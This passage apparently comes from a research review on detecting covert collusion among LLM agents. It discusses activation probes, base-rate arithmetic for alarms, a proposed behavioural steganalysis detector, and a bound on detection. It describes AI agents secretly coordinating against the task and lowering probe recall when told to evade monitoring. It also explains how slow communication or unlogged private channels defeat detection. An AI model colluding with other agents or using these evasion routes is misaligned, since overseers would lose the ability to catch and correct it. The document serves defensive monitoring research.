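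Using the result as an alarm would also require a new threshold. The existing one was set for 1% false alarms on the original committees. At that threshold, the probe trained with refusers flagged every group with the collusive copy, but also 21% of groups with the honest copy and 28% with the original model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms in either control but caught only 14% of the collusive groups.

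There is some evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while the colluders were writing, successful collusion fell from 41% to 26%, while removing a random direction had no such effect. Adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude. The researchers suggest that the direction represents having a collusive goal more than deciding to act on it.

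### One correct alarm in 23

The free-choice probe comes closest to detecting a decision, so its recall of 45% is the relevant figure for an operator who wants to catch collusion and not just instructions. Suppose one group in 1,000 colludes. Among 100,000 groups, 100 are colluding and the probe catches 45 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent groups. The share of alarms that are correct is

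45 / (45 + 999) = 4.3%,

or about one in 23. For half the alarms to be correct, about one group in 46 would have to collude.

A stricter threshold raises the share of alarms that are correct, but it misses more colluding groups. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, recall falls to 24%, so the probe catches 24 colluding groups and flags about 100 innocent ones. About 19% of its alarms are correct.

The false-alarm rate may also rise in a new setting. For the probe trained with refusers, a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on the committee task gave 2.5% in code review, and one set on code review gave 4.0% on the committee task. If the free-choice probe had a false-alarm rate of 4% and the same recall, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. An operator can correct the threshold by testing the probe on honest groups doing the new task, provided those groups really are honest.

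Colluders may also try to evade a probe. With the threshold fixed, telling the agents that someone was monitoring them reduced the recall of the probe trained with refusers from 87% to 71%. Telling the colluders to avoid detection reduced it to 55%. Scores had fallen for all the agents, so resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. Neither study tested agents trained to evade a probe.

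### Detecting collusion from behaviour alone

Probes need access to every agent's activations, which a company won't have when its agents deal with another company's. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this situation. In one planned test setting, agents from competing suppliers bid for contracts on a shared platform, and some of them secretly agree who should win each round. The other settings are peer review and code review.

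The monitor has access to the task rules and some or all of the agents' messages, tool calls and timing, but not their private prompts or model internals. The colluders may know how the detector works and revise their instructions to avoid it, without retraining the model. They can't see the honest runs used to set the detector's threshold.

The detector would look for statistical links between what agents do and who benefits, then check whether those links disappear when it shuffles the agents' identities. It would combine this evidence with unusual patterns in wording, timing and tool use. Its threshold would come from runs without collusion.

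The study has no measured results. Ghanem labels the recall and AUROC figures in its tables "illustrative placeholders" to replace with real data later, so they are not evidence that the detector works.

The study does contain a mathematical limit, which extends the earlier limit on graph-only detectors to everything the monitor can see:

recall ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)

Here ε, the relative entropy, measures how much the records of colluding groups differ statistically from those of innocent groups. If ε is 0.005, the square root of ε/2 is 0.05, so a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 6% of colluding groups.

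Ghanem also concludes that colluders who communicate slowly enough can always avoid detection. The formula doesn't establish this for a group that keeps colluding, because watching longer can raise this limit too. If each of 100 independent rounds contributes 0.005, the total is 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%, though a detector might still fall well short.

The planned controls would need to include honest groups that coordinate. Otherwise the detector could flag any group whose members work together, as the early probes did.

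### Which methods have faced the same episodes

A fair comparison would give a graph detector, a text monitor, a behavioural detector and a probe the same episodes. No study here has done so:

| Source of the episodes | Graph | Text | Behaviour or outcome | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NARCBench's blackjack games | No | Yes | No | Yes |
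| Colosseum | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GroupGuard | Yes, with labels taken from the text | Yes | Only as a follow-up test | No |
| Ghanem | Planned | Planned | Planned | Planned |

The missing test of a graph against a probe could be run on the public committee and code-review episodes, without a new simulation. The closest equivalent to a graph detector in that study is a classifier that used message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size. It separated colluders from control agents with an AUROC of 0.883, but from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.542.

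In the committee episodes, every agent addresses the whole group once per round, so a graph of the public links alone would not reveal coordination. The same is true of GroupGuard's graph without its labels.

Adding the private channel to the graph would help a great deal, because 1,000 of the 1,900 innocent episodes have no such channel, and an auditor looking for secret agreements could clear those without reading a message. The graph could not separate colluders from most of the other 900, because honest coordinators or refusers usually exchange private messages in those episodes too. It would also miss a colluder acting alone.

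An auditor could combine the two methods by running the probe only on groups with private exchanges. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 groups have such exchanges, including all 100 that are colluding. With the same recall and false-alarm rate as before, the probe would catch 45 colluding groups and flag 49 innocent ones, so 48% of its alarms would be correct instead of 4%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the free-choice probe makes most of its worst mistakes on honest groups that coordinate in private. If the log omitted the private channel, this filter would exclude every colluding group, and the probe would never examine them.
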